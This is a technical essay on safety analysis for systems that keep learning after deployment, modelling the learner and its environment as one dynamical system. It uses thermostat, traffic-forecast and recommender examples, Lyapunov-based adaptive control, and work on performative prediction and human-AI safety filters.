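# Analysing a learner and its environment as one dynamical system for safety

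## Why a system that keeps learning needs a different safety analysis

Most machine-learning models stop learning before they are released. The developer trains the model, fixes its parameters and tests it, and the test results still apply after release because the model no longer changes. Other systems keep learning in use. An adaptive autopilot retunes itself as the aircraft burns fuel and grows lighter, and a video recommender learns from clicks on its own recommendations. The learner's actions affect its environment, the environment supplies its next data, and those data change the learner. To judge whether such a system is safe, an analyst has to treat the learner and its environment as a single dynamical system, meaning a set of variables and a rule that determines their next values from their present ones.

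### A thermostat that tunes itself

Take a heating-and-cooling unit that reads the temperature of a room every ten minutes. Write x for the room's temperature minus the target. The unit applies power in proportion to the error, u = −θx, where the fixed number θ is its gain. If one unit of power moves the room by b degrees before the next reading, and the walls leak little heat, then

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) = (1 − bθ)·x(t).

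The error x is the state, whose present value determines what happens next. The gain θ is a parameter, an adjustable number in the controller. The room is the environment, which control engineers call the plant. The loop has feedback because the error sets the power and the power sets the next error. When x = 0, the rule gives x(t+1) = x(t), so zero error is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if disturbances die away, which happens here when |1 − bθ| < 1, or equivalently when the gain is between 0 and 2/b. Above 2/b, each correction overshoots by more than the original error. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) illustrates this kind of stability with a thermostat that returns a bath to its original temperature after it has been chilled or overheated.

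Engineers often prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function instead of working out the system's path. A Lyapunov function is a non-negative quantity V that never increases as the system moves, so V(t+1) ≤ V(t). For the thermostat, V = x² works because V(t+1) = (1 − bθ)²·V(t). With b = 1 and θ = 0.5, V falls to a quarter of its value at every reading.

Now let a second thermostat adjust its own gain. Its designer reasons that a large error means the gain is too low, and adds an update rule, a procedure that changes the parameter in response to data:

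θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ·x(t)², with γ = 0.01.

The learner starts with a gain of 0.5 in two cases, one where the room is 5 degrees too cold and one where it is 20 degrees too cold.

| Reading | Error x (start −5) | Gain θ | Error x (start −20) | Gain θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.50 | −20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.75 | −10 | 4.50 |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.81 | +35 | 5.50 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.82 | −157.5 | 17.75 |

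The temperature in the first room settles. In the second, the initial error drives the gain past 2, the unit overcorrects, the bigger error drives the gain higher, and the temperature swings ever more widely. A real heater's maximum power would limit these swings, but nothing in the update rule would. Someone watching only the thermometer would have found the first reading reassuring, because the error had halved and x² had fallen from 400 to 100. Over the same ten minutes, the gain had risen from 0.5 to 4.5.

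A frozen analysis holds the parameters fixed and studies only the environment's motion. Applied to the second thermostat at θ = 0.5, it finds the room stable from any starting temperature, and that is a correct statement about a thermostat nobody installed. A coupled analysis puts the parameters into the state. Its object is the pair (x, θ), and it needs both rules:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ(t)) and θ(t+1) = g(θ(t), x(t)).

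When the thermostat and the room are analysed as one system, they have a line of equilibria, because learning stops wherever the error x is zero, whatever the gain θ is. Some of these equilibria are unstable. At x = 0, θ = 3, for example, the slightest draught will move the system away from equilibrium. A Lyapunov function of x alone therefore cannot show whether an equilibrium is stable.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, face the same difficulty with multilayer neural networks that update themselves from a live sensor stream. Under their assumptions, the squared prediction error never increases. But many different settings of the weights produce the same output, so the weights need not converge even as the error falls. To extend the proof to the weights, they have to add damping and require sufficiently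 varied data.

### What a frozen analysis leaves out

An obvious repair is to run the frozen analysis again for every parameter value the learner passes through. If each frozen system is stable, surely the moving one is as well. It need not be, even when the coefficients move on a fixed timetable and no learning takes place. Consider two variables that obey

dx₁/dt = (−1 + a·cos²t)·x₁ + (1 − a·sin t·cos t)·x₂
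dx₂/dt = (−1 − a·sin t·cos t)·x₁ + (−1 + a·sin²t)·x₂

with a = 1.5. Stop the clock at any instant, keep the coefficients at their values for that instant, and every solution dies away at the rate e^(−t/4). Let the clock run, and x₁ = e^(t/2)·cos t, x₂ = −e^(t/2)·sin t is a solution, as substitution confirms. Its size doubles about every 1.4 units of time.

Analysing a changing system as if it were frozen at one moment omits a term that can make it unstable. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) derives this term for linear systems dx/dt = A(t)x by splitting the matrix A into its decay rates, D, and the directions along which those rates apply, P. Negative rates are enough for stability when A is constant. If A changes, the directions turn, which adds a term, P⁻¹·dP/dt, that can outweigh the decay. This term is small if A changes slowly, so the frozen analysis holds when the coefficients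 are shown to change slowly enough relative to the decay.

Analysing a system with its coefficients frozen at one instant can also make a safe system look unsafe. *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems* gives the example of a one-variable equation whose growth rate is multiplied by 1 − 90·cos²(t/α). When the cosine is zero, this factor is +1, and a system frozen at that instant grows without limit. But the factor is positive only briefly and averages −44, so the real system returns to zero from every starting point, however fast or slow the coefficients vary. For other examples in the paper, the proof of stability holds only if the coefficients change slowly enough.

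Both of these results concern coefficients that change on a fixed schedule. A learner's parameters depend on the data, which in turn depend on the parameters, so an analyst cannot write down such a schedule in advance. For example, the tuning thermostat behaves differently over time if it starts at 5 degrees than if it starts at 20.

### Four lines of work

The psychiatrist Ashby wanted to know how a nervous system could be a machine and still come to behave adaptively. His example was a kitten that at first blunders about near a fire and later sits at a sensible distance. He began by treating the organism and its environment as one system, because each acts on the other. He considered the line between them partly a matter of convenience. A chisel, for example, can be treated as part of the sculptor or part of the marble, depending on the purpose.

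To test the argument Ashby built a machine, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's deflection. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives the equation of motion as

d²xᵢ/dt² = h·Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ − j·dxᵢ/dt,

where xᵢ is the output of unit i, the weight aᵢₖ sets the strength and sign of the signal from unit k, h scales the signals and j is drag. With the weights fixed, the magnets either settle at the centre or run away. Ashby then put the weights on stepping switches, 25 positions to a unit and 390,625 combinations in all, with values from a table of random numbers. Whenever a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, its switch began to step, and it went on stepping until the magnet came back. In one run Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnet ran away, and the first new setting happened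 to restore it. After a second reversal the machine went through three bad settings and stopped at the fourth.

In his 1952 book, Ashby counted eight variables that together determine everything the homeostat does, the four magnet deflections and the four switch positions. An observer who sees only the magnets sees a device that changes its behaviour for no visible reason. A coupled analysis tracks all eight variables, while a frozen analysis treats the switch positions as fixed. The book also compares the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot. An autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round would keep increasing every roll. A homeostat in its place would do so only until the roll was large enough to trip its switches, and would then find a setting that levelled the aircraft. But it has to leave the safe region before it can learn, and nothing in the mechanism limits how far the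 aircraft rolls in the meantime or how many bad settings come up before a good one.

Adaptive control developed in the 1950s, mainly because high-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that no single set of controller gains worked for all of them. Engineers wanted a controller that could tune itself in flight to a plant it did not fully know. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021), Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive system in 1957 as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The next year, Whitaker and colleagues published the MIT rule, dθ/dt = −k·e·∇e, which moves the parameters down the gradient of the squared tracking error e. The rule was a natural choice, but it could become unstable, particularly when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. From the 1960s,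 researchers responded by choosing the Lyapunov function first and deriving the update rule from it. In the 1980s, they had to add protection against disturbances and against behaviour that the model of the plant left out.

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, applied Ashby's approach to robots and simulated animals. To design and explain agents whose behaviour arises from the agent and its environment together, Beer modelled the two as coupled dynamical systems. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* defines systems as coupled when the state of each affects some parameters of the other. Beer used the framework first to build and then to analyse a walking controller for a legged agent. In Beer's account, an agent fits its environment if the paths of the joint system satisfy a given constraint. This definition suits safety work well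 because it applies to the whole path, including the transient, which is the period before the system settles.

A later simulation shows what we can miss by studying an agent separately from its environment. *The situated HKB model* runs a standard model of coordinated rhythms without input, in a closed loop with its environment, and with a replay of the input that a closed-loop agent had generated. The replay produced enlarged fluctuations that were absent in the closed-loop agent, and neither open-loop version revealed how behaviour would change as the agent's sensors became more sensitive. This is one small model, so it does not show how often the problem arises elsewhere. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a learner's test results on logged data will hold once its own actions shape the data.

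Economists had debated since Morgenstern in 1928 whether a published forecast can stay accurate despite its own effect on the economy. The standard theory of machine learning nevertheless continued to assume that a model's predictions don't affect the source of its data, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in a survey titled *Performative Prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in the founding paper, also titled *Performative Prediction*, which first appeared in 2020. For example, if a bank's model marks an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining on such data leads to a model that further retraining doesn't change. They defined the distribution map D(θ) as the distribution of data that results from deploying parameters θ. Retraining then becomes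 an update rule: θ(t+1) is whichever θ has the lowest expected loss on data from D(θ(t)). A model that this rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium, as zero error is for the thermostat.

### Three ways to change after deployment

A deployed system can change in more than one place, and "the weights are fixed" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Let m stand for whatever the system stores outside its parameters, such as notes, a database of past cases, a log of training data, or a language model's context, the text it has before it when it produces the next word. The full coupled system is then

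x(t+1) = f(x(t), m(t), θ(t))
m(t+1) = h(m(t), x(t), θ(t))
θ(t+1) = g(θ(t), m(t), x(t)).

In the tuning thermostat, g acts at every step and m is empty. In an assistant with fixed weights and a growing file of notes, θ(t+1) = θ(t) always, and everything the assistant learns goes into m. An analysis that fixes only θ therefore doesn't freeze this system. Like Ashby's observer watching the magnets, the analyst sees the behaviour change without knowing why. Under periodic retraining, θ stays constant for N steps while m collects data, and at step N the developer replaces θ with a fit to the data in m. The retraining rule of Perdomo and colleagues is a simplified version of this case that leaves out x. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the distribution map has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. That is reasonable if the population settles between retrainings and keeps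 no trace of earlier models. If a recommender has permanently changed its users' habits, the equations must include x.

| What changes | Usual speed | What an operator can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, continuously | Every step or every few steps | θ, if someone saved a checkpoint (a stored copy of the parameters) before the trouble began |
| Memory or context | Within a single exchange | m, by deletion, provided no copy has gone elsewhere |
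| Parameters, by periodic retraining | Days to months between changes | θ, by redeploying the previous version; the data log needs separate cleaning |

The faster a system changes, the less time there is to test each change before it takes effect. Periodic retraining gives developers time to evaluate each new version fully before release, although they cannot evaluate the data that the release will produce. If a system keeps notes that alter its next reply, there is almost no time to test their effect.

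The last column lists only parts of the learner and omits x. Restoring a checkpoint does not restore the environment. Suppose the operator of the runaway thermostat resets the gain to its tested value of 0.5 at the third reading, when the room is 157.5 degrees below target. If the operator also switches off the update rule, the error halves at every reading, and the room is within a degree of its target after eight readings. If the update rule stays on, the gain at the next reading is about 249.

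## Writing down the combined system and the safety requirement

The self-tuning thermostat had two variables, both easy to spot. In a deployed product, the analyst has to find the variables before writing any equations, and missing one can reverse the conclusion about whether the system is safe. The analyst then has to choose a safety requirement. Engineers have several formulas for a well-behaved system, but a harmful system can satisfy any of them.

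### Finding the variables

Anything with memory belongs in the state, meaning anything that carries a trace of the past. To check a list for gaps, imagine two copies of the system that agree on every listed variable and receive the same inputs from then on. If they could still behave differently, something is missing. A video recommender that learns from clicks has at least five kinds of memory. (A prime marks the next value, so x′ is short for x(t+1).)

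| What has memory | In the recommender | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The videos on offer, which creators adapt to what gets watched | x′ = f(x, h, θ) |
| Users | Their tastes, habits and trust | h′ = k(h, x, θ) |
| Parameters | The network's weights | θ′ = θ + η·v′ |
| Optimiser state | A running total of recent corrections, which smooths the updates | v′ = βv + latest correction |
| Stored data | The log of clicks awaiting the next training run | log′ = log + new clicks − expired clicks |

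Delays also count as memory. If the learner trains on clicks from three days ago, the state must hold three days of clicks, with one variable for each day. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models a population whose groups hear about a new classifier at different times. Group 1 reacts to the current classifier, group 2 to the previous one, and so on. With k groups, the state holds k distributions, and each distribution moves along one place every round. Next to each equation, the analyst also notes how fast its variable changes, for example the share of the remaining gap it closes in one step.

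The users' equation is the hardest to write, and published models keep it simple. In another model from Brown and colleagues, the population's data distribution d moves a fixed fraction δ of the way towards its full response to the current model, so d′ = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ), where D is the distribution map. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such dynamics as a decision process whose state is the current distribution and whose action is the choice of model. A whole distribution is an unwieldy state. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) instead tracks only the share of each user group, which changes with the model's accuracy for that group.

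*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) represents a person's trust in an AI's reports as a single number, updated by trust′ = 0.6·trust + 0.4·confidence, where confidence measures how far the AI's answer is from 50/50. In the simulation, people with more trust repeat a confident report more often, and the repeats go back to the AI even though they contain no new evidence.

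The 0.6 and 0.4 are assumptions, and real people seem to change their beliefs less smoothly. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses how people revised their stated beliefs over repeated AI feedback. The average shift was cautious because it combined many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed a lot. An equation fitted to the average would describe few of these people.

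### A forecast that changes the traffic

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road. With no forecast the delay would be m minutes (m is a constant here, unlike the stored memory m of the previous section). The app's forecast is θ. Drivers who see it change their routes, which changes the delay by x minutes, so the actual delay is x + m. The two parts follow

x′ = x + α(cθ − x)
θ′ = θ + η(x + m − θ).

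At each step the drivers' response moves a fraction α of the way towards cθ, where c is the eventual change in delay per minute of forecast delay. The app moves its forecast a fraction η, the learning rate, of the way towards the delay it has just observed. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, traffic predictions can be self-negating, which makes c negative, while content recommendations can be self-fulfilling, which makes c positive.

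Let α = η = 0.5. If the app freezes its forecast, the drivers' response covers half the remaining distance to cθ at every step and settles. If the drivers freeze their response, the forecast covers half the remaining distance to x + m at every step and also settles. Each part is therefore stable when the other is frozen, whatever the value of c.

The coupled system is at equilibrium when x = cθ and θ = x + m, which gives θ* = m/(1 − c). Write p and q for the distances of x and θ from their equilibrium values. Then

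p′ = (1 − α)·p + αc·q
q′ = η·p + (1 − η)·q.

The four coefficients form the joint matrix, with rows (1 − α, αc) and (η, 1 − η). Its eigenvalues λ are the factors by which the system multiplies particular patterns of error at each step. The system is stable if every eigenvalue has size below 1, and a complex pair means that it oscillates. For this matrix the eigenvalues solve

λ² − (2 − α − η)λ + (1 − α)(1 − η) − αηc = 0.

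If drivers respond strongly, with c = −5, the equation becomes λ² − λ + 1.5 = 0, so λ = 0.5 ± 1.12i. Both roots have size √1.5, or about 1.22, so the oscillation grows by about 22% a step. If the app learns ten times more slowly, with η = 0.05, the equation is λ² − 1.45λ + 0.6 = 0 and the size falls to √0.6, or about 0.77. The table shows both versions with m = 6, starting from x = 0 and θ = 0. At equilibrium the forecast would be one minute, and it would be correct.

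| Step | Forecast (η = 0.5) | Actual delay | Forecast (η = 0.05) | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 8.4 | −21.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −17.5 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A negative delay means a faster journey than usual. A real road would limit the swings. The fast learner raises its forecast while drivers are still reacting to the last one. By the time the road has emptied, the forecast is far too high, and the correction overshoots the other way. When the eigenvalues are complex, their squared size equals the constant term of the characteristic equation, 0.5 + 2η. This must be below 1 for the swings to die out, so the learning rate must stay below 0.25.

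That limit holds only if the list of variables is complete. If the app learns from data one step old, the state gains a third variable and the limit drops to about 0.13. Optimiser state can cause instability at an even lower η. Many training procedures use momentum, a running total of past corrections like v in the first table. With β = 0.9 and the apparently safe η = 0.05, the largest eigenvalue pair has size 1.10 and the oscillation grows again. The learner would still settle if the drivers' response were fixed, so a test on logged data would not reveal the problem.

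Slower learning cannot help when c is above 1. Put λ = 1 into the left-hand side of the eigenvalue equation and it reduces to αη(1 − c), which is negative for c > 1. For large λ the left-hand side is positive, so it must cross zero somewhere above 1. An eigenvalue above 1 therefore exists for every positive learning rate. With c = 2 and α = 0.5, the growth looks like this:

| Learning rate η | Largest eigenvalue | Steps for the error to double |
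|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.207 | about 4 |
| 0.05 | 1.042 | about 17 |
| 0.005 | 1.005 | about 142 |

The reason is easiest to see when learning is very slow. Drivers or users then finish responding before the parameter has moved much, so x is close to cθ, and the learner's error is multiplied by roughly 1 − η(1 − c) at each step. A later section covers averaging theory, which gives the conditions under which this approximation is accurate. For c = −5 the factor is 1 − 6η. Each update is in the right direction but too large, so a smaller η fixes the problem. For c = 2 the factor is 1 + η. Each update moves the learner further from equilibrium, and a smaller η only slows the divergence.

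Slower learning gives more time to notice the problem, but to remove it, the designer has to weaken the response or restrain the parameter. For instance, adding a pull of −ηκθ to the update rule moves the threshold from c = 1 to c = 1 + κ, but the forecasts then settle away from the true value.

The relevant response is the eventual one, which can be much larger than the immediate one. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the outcome follows d′ = 1 + εd + εθ and the learner always sets θ to the latest outcome. If the population had no memory (no εd term), retraining would converge for any ε below 1. With memory, it converges only for ε below ½. In the two-equation model, this is because c = ε/(1 − ε), which passes 1 at ε = ½. At ε = 0.6, an analyst who measured the response after one step would find 0.6 and expect the system to settle, although the eventual response is 1.5.

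### Five candidate requirements

Let z stand for the full state, including the parameters, and z* for the equilibrium.

| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | z(t) → z* | The system settles at the equilibrium |
| Ultimate boundedness | After some time T, ‖z(t) − z*‖ ≤ B | Errors enter a region of known size and stay there |
| Forward invariance | If z(0) is in S, then z(t) is in S for all t | A system that starts in the set S never leaves it |
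| Limit on transients | ‖z(t) − z*‖ ≤ d·δᵗ·‖z(0) − z*‖, with δ < 1 and d known | Errors die away and have a known maximum on the way |
| Low regret | Σℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σℓₜ(θ) grows more slowly than t | Average loss approaches that of the best single fixed model on the same data |

**Convergence** means that a system settles, but it may settle in a bad state. Suppose a recommender follows the same two equations with c = 0.9, where m = 1 is a user's original interest in gambling videos, x is the interest that recommendations have added, and θ is the predicted total. The system converges and its prediction becomes exactly right, but the user's interest is then ten times its original level. Accuracy is a poor safeguard more generally. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however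 people respond, but that such predictions are often undesirable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining has a single resting point, where the loss can exceed the best achievable loss by any amount.

**Ultimate boundedness** is often the strongest guarantee an engineer can get, because real disturbances never stop. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) uses a closely related condition, under which the effects of all past disturbances add up to a finite total. If x′ = 0.5x + w and the disturbance w never exceeds 1 in size, the total is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so the error ends up no larger than about 2. But the bound can be useless. If the oscillating traffic forecaster's forecasts are capped at 20 minutes either way, the drivers' effect on the delay stays within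 about 100 minutes, so the system is ultimately bounded. Its equilibrium still repels every nearby state, though, and the swings continue inside that bound.

What forward invariance guarantees depends on how the analyst defines the set S. Suppose the recommender has c = 1 and α = η = 0.5, again with m = 1, and the operator requires only that the prediction error stay within 1. The error is 0.5 after one step and stays there, so the requirement holds from every starting point. This S doesn't limit the user's interest, which rises by 0.25 a step indefinitely.

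**A limit on transients** caps how large an error can become before it decays. The constant d sets this limit, and the eigenvalues determine the decay rate δ but not d. In the stable traffic forecaster with η = 0.05, the eigenvalues have size 0.77, yet a forecast that starts one minute off pushes the delay 3.8 minutes off by the third step. An engineer who knows d can decide whether such a peak is tolerable. The limit covers only the variables in the formula, so a pump controller that never exceeds its permitted daily draw can still empty an aquifer if rain refills it more slowly than the pump drains it.

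A **low regret** requirement compares the learner with fixed alternatives on data that the learner helped to produce. Suppose the self-reinforcing recommender has c = 2 and m = 1, and the designer restricts predictions to between 0 and 100. The prediction climbs to 100 and the user's interest to 201. The best fixed prediction on those data is also 100, so the average regret goes to zero even though the prediction stays wrong by 101. Holding the prediction at 1 from the start would have led to an interest of about 3, but regret doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only on the data produced with the learner's actual predictions.

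In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that the models produced by any low-regret learner form a mixture that is performatively stable, meaning that retraining gives no reason to change it. They also cite worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss when the loss takes people's responses into account. Brown and colleagues remark that regret has no clear interpretation when the data adapt to the learner.

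Even low regret does not guarantee that a system is stable. Karapetyan and colleagues study linear controllers and measure regret against the best control signal in hindsight. They show that if the cost of each step grows with the size of the state, a controller whose regret grows at most linearly with time is stable. That condition on the cost fails when future costs are discounted. For example, if an error grows by 10% a step, its squared cost grows by 21% a step. With a discount of 20% a step, the total cost stays finite even though the error grows forever.

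Of the five, forward invariance is the best basis for a safety requirement, because an analyst can define S to exclude the harmful states directly. The other properties are useful mainly for proving that the system will stay in S. S must also exclude states that are not yet harmful but make harm unavoidable. For example, a car speeding towards stationary traffic has not yet crashed, but past a certain point no braking will prevent a crash.

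### Judging safety over the interaction with people

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI systems that talk to people. Bajcsy and Fisac object to judging a model's outputs one at a time, because the consequences depend on what the user does next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn and the chatbot suggests putting the kernels in a bowl. The suggestion isn't dangerous by itself, but a few turns later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe answer would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start, which requires the chatbot to anticipate the child's later actions.

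They define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs at all times. Needs such as avoiding injury or financial ruin are constraints, and no amount of helpfulness elsewhere makes up for violating one. Their model has one equation each for the world w, the person's internal state h and the AI's internal state a:

w′ = f(w, u, v)
h′ = g(h, u, v, what the person observes)
a′ = k(a, u, v, what the AI observes),

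where u is the AI's action and v the person's. Some combinations of w and h violate a critical need, and these form the failure set. The AI cannot observe h directly, so in practice it must avoid every internal state in which it judges that a failure may have occurred. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not notice that it has caused psychological harm.

The safe set then contains every state from which the AI can avoid failure forever, whatever the person does within stated limits. Bajcsy and Fisac compute it as a game. Let ℓ(a) measure the distance to failure, with negative values inside the failure set. The AI chooses its actions to maximise the smallest value ℓ ever takes, and an imaginary opponent chooses the person's actions to minimise it. A state is safe if the result is at least zero.

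They use this to derive a safety filter, which replaces the AI's proposed action when that action would lead out of the safe region. If the filter's assessment of future safety is correct and the person stays within the limits, the system never enters the failure set. A later section compares such filters with barrier functions, a related way to keep a system inside a set.

This framework covers more of the state than most safety tests do, but it must be extended for a system that keeps learning. In the chatbot example, the AI's internal state, *a*, encodes the conversation, and a fixed network determines how *a* changes. If live data also change the network's weights, *a* must include the weights too.

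To model people, the designer needs only a set of actions that a person might take in each situation, not a full theory of behaviour. The actions have no probabilities attached, which is an advantage for unusual users whom a statistical model would neglect. The set must include everything that people actually do for the guarantee to apply, but if it includes every possible action, there may be no safe states left.

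The traffic example shows what such limits have to contain. With α = 0.5 and η = 0.05, the system is stable for any constant c between −21 and 1, so the designer can tolerate great uncertainty about overcorrection. Slower learning extends the lower end of this range but leaves the upper limit at 1. The designer therefore mainly needs to establish whether people's eventual response could ever be self-reinforcing enough to reach that limit.

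Changes in people's responses can cause the same problem as the changing coefficients in the previous section. If c stays at −20 for three steps, then at 0.9 for four, and this cycle repeats, errors grow by about 30% every seven steps, even though both values lie inside the stable range. The game guards against this because its opponent can change the response at every step.

An average c below 1 can also hide users who are in a runaway loop. Suppose a service learns a separate θ for each user, and 80% of users do not respond to it while 20% respond with c = 2.5. The average is 0.5, but a fifth of the users are in a runaway loop. *The Belief Update Gate* found many unmoved reports, which suggests that such a split could occur in practice, although it measured stated beliefs and not the c of any deployed system.

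Nobody has a reliable way to obtain these limits for a general-purpose assistant. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a population responds by a fixed rule, let alone measure how sensitive that rule is. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate a range of human responses, and expect assurances to be statistical at best for the foreseeable future.

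In a follow-up paper, *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built such a guardrail and tested it on tasks that included advising a simulated driver. They gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to persuade the driver to make it. With an ordinary simulated driver, 84.9% of trips ended safely at the goal, compared with 82.4% for an unguarded model. With a driver that took advice only when convinced it was urgent, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%. The guardrail helped in both cases, but the type of driver made far more difference. The experiment also replaced the theory's worst-case person with one fixed simulated driver at a time, so its results are evidence about those two drivers and don't guarantee safety with others.

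Whether a state belongs to the safe set also depends on what happens indefinitely far ahead, and current models predict distant risks poorly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model forecasts the consequences of an agent's next action. Forecasts of safety violations became substantially worse over longer horizons. Only showing the forecasts to the agent Qwen3.5-27B lowered its safety score on digital office tasks from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100, while letting the forecasts block its actions raised the score to 85.1. Some of the safety gains persisted even after the researchers corrupted the content of the forecasts, so a better score is weak evidence that a guardrail's forecasts are accurate.

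## Deriving an update rule that comes with a stability proof

The self-tuning thermostat's update rule was a plausible guess. A designer can instead derive a rule by writing down a Lyapunov function of both the state and the parameters, finding the terms that could make it increase, and choosing an update rule that cancels them. Annaswamy and Fradkov list Grayson (1963) and Parks (1966) among the engineers who proposed this method as a replacement for the MIT rule. They remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule used only part of a Lyapunov function, because its cost function included the tracking error but not the parameter error.

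### One state and one gain

Take a plant whose state x, left alone, grows at an unknown rate a. The controller pushes back in proportion to x with an adjustable gain k, so

dx/dt = ax − kx.

If the designer knew a, any fixed gain above it would do. Let k* = a + 1, the gain at which x would decay as e^(−t). The designer doesn't know k* either, but can still use it in the proof. Since a = k* − 1, the equation becomes

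dx/dt = −x − (k − k*)x.

The obvious Lyapunov function, x²/2, changes at the rate −x² − (k − k*)x². The second term is positive whenever the gain is below k*, so x²/2 can increase. The remedy is to add a term for the error in the gain:

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ), with γ > 0.

The new term changes at the rate (k − k*)/γ · dk/dt. Adding the two rates gives

dV/dt = −x² + (k − k*)·[(1/γ)·dk/dt − x²].

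The designer doesn't know whether k − k* is positive or negative, but choosing the update rule dk/dt = γx² makes the square bracket zero, which leaves dV/dt = −x². The rule doesn't contain the unknown k*, so the controller needs to measure only x.

Because V never rises above its initial value, x and k both stay bounded. Integrating dV/dt = −x² also shows that the integral of x² over all time is at most V(0). Since this integral is finite and x changes at a bounded rate, x converges to zero by Barbalat's lemma. This holds for any value of a and any starting point. In the terms of the previous section, every set V ≤ c is forward invariant, and it bounds the state and the gain together.

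The path itself follows from dividing one equation by the other. This gives x·dx = (a − k)·dk/γ, and integrating from k(0) = 0 gives

x² = x(0)² + (2ak − k²)/γ.

The right-hand side is largest at k = a, so the peak of x is √(x(0)² + a²/γ). Learning stops when x = 0, which happens at k = a + √(a² + γx(0)²). For a = 3 and x(0) = 1:

| Learning rate γ | Peak of x | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 3 + √10 ≈ 6.16 |
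| 16 | √(25/16) = 1.25 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 100 | √1.09 ≈ 1.04 | 3 + √109 ≈ 13.4 |

Here k* is 4, but the gain rises past 4 and settles at whatever value it has reached once x has decayed to zero. k* is used only in the proof, and any value above a would have worked. The controller can therefore bring the state to zero without learning any particular "right" gain.

With γ = 1, the state more than triples before the controller starts to reduce it, even though V falls the whole time. V can fall while x grows because the gain error's contribution to V shrinks faster than the state's contribution grows. An engineer who knows only that a is at most 3 can still use the peak formula to bound the transient, and choose γ to make that bound tolerable. The table also shows that reducing the transient this way raises the final gain, which causes other problems in more complex plants.

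The proof requires the controller to act continuously. The thermostat that ran away used the same update rule, γx², but corrected only once every ten minutes, so a gain above 2 made it overshoot. The proof also requires the designer to know which way the control pushes. If someone reverses the connection, the plant becomes dx/dt = ax + kx, and the rule raises the gain that is driving x upwards. Unlike Ashby's homeostat, the rule cannot recover from this reversal.

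The rule can also only raise the gain, so a disturbance that never stops would push k up for ever. A common protection is a leak, which pulls the gain back towards zero:

dk/dt = γ(x² − σk).

Now dV/dt = −x² − σ(k − k*)k. Because 2pq never exceeds p² + q² for any numbers p and q, this is at most

−x² − (σ/2)(k − k*)² + (σ/2)k*².

With σ = 0.01 and k* = 4, the last term is 0.08. V must fall whenever x² + 0.005(k − 4)² is greater than 0.08, but it may rise when that sum is smaller. The proof now guarantees only ultimate boundedness, not convergence. In this system x does not in fact converge to zero, because the system settles at k = 3 and x = √0.03, or about 0.17, where the leak exactly offsets the learning.

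### Following a reference model

In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model of how the plant should respond to commands, and the controller learns gains that make the real plant match it. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = ax + bu, where u is the control and the designer knows only that b is positive. The reference model is dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, where r is the command. The controller applies u = θ₁x + θ₂r, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the learned gains.

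If the gains were θ₁* = −(a + 1)/b and θ₂* = 1/b, the plant would obey the reference model exactly. For any other gains, the tracking error e = x − x_m follows

de/dt = −e + b(θ₁ − θ₁*)x + b(θ₂ − θ₂*)r.

The Lyapunov function again has a term for each unknown:

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)·[(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + (θ₂ − θ₂*)²].

The update rules dθ₁/dt = −γex and dθ₂/dt = −γer cancel both unwanted terms and leave dV/dt = −e². Each rule multiplies the error e by the regressor, which is the signal that the rule's parameter multiplies. Annaswamy and Fradkov write the field's standard rule in the same form, dθ/dt = −k·e·φ, and note that the regressor φ need not be the gradient of any loss.

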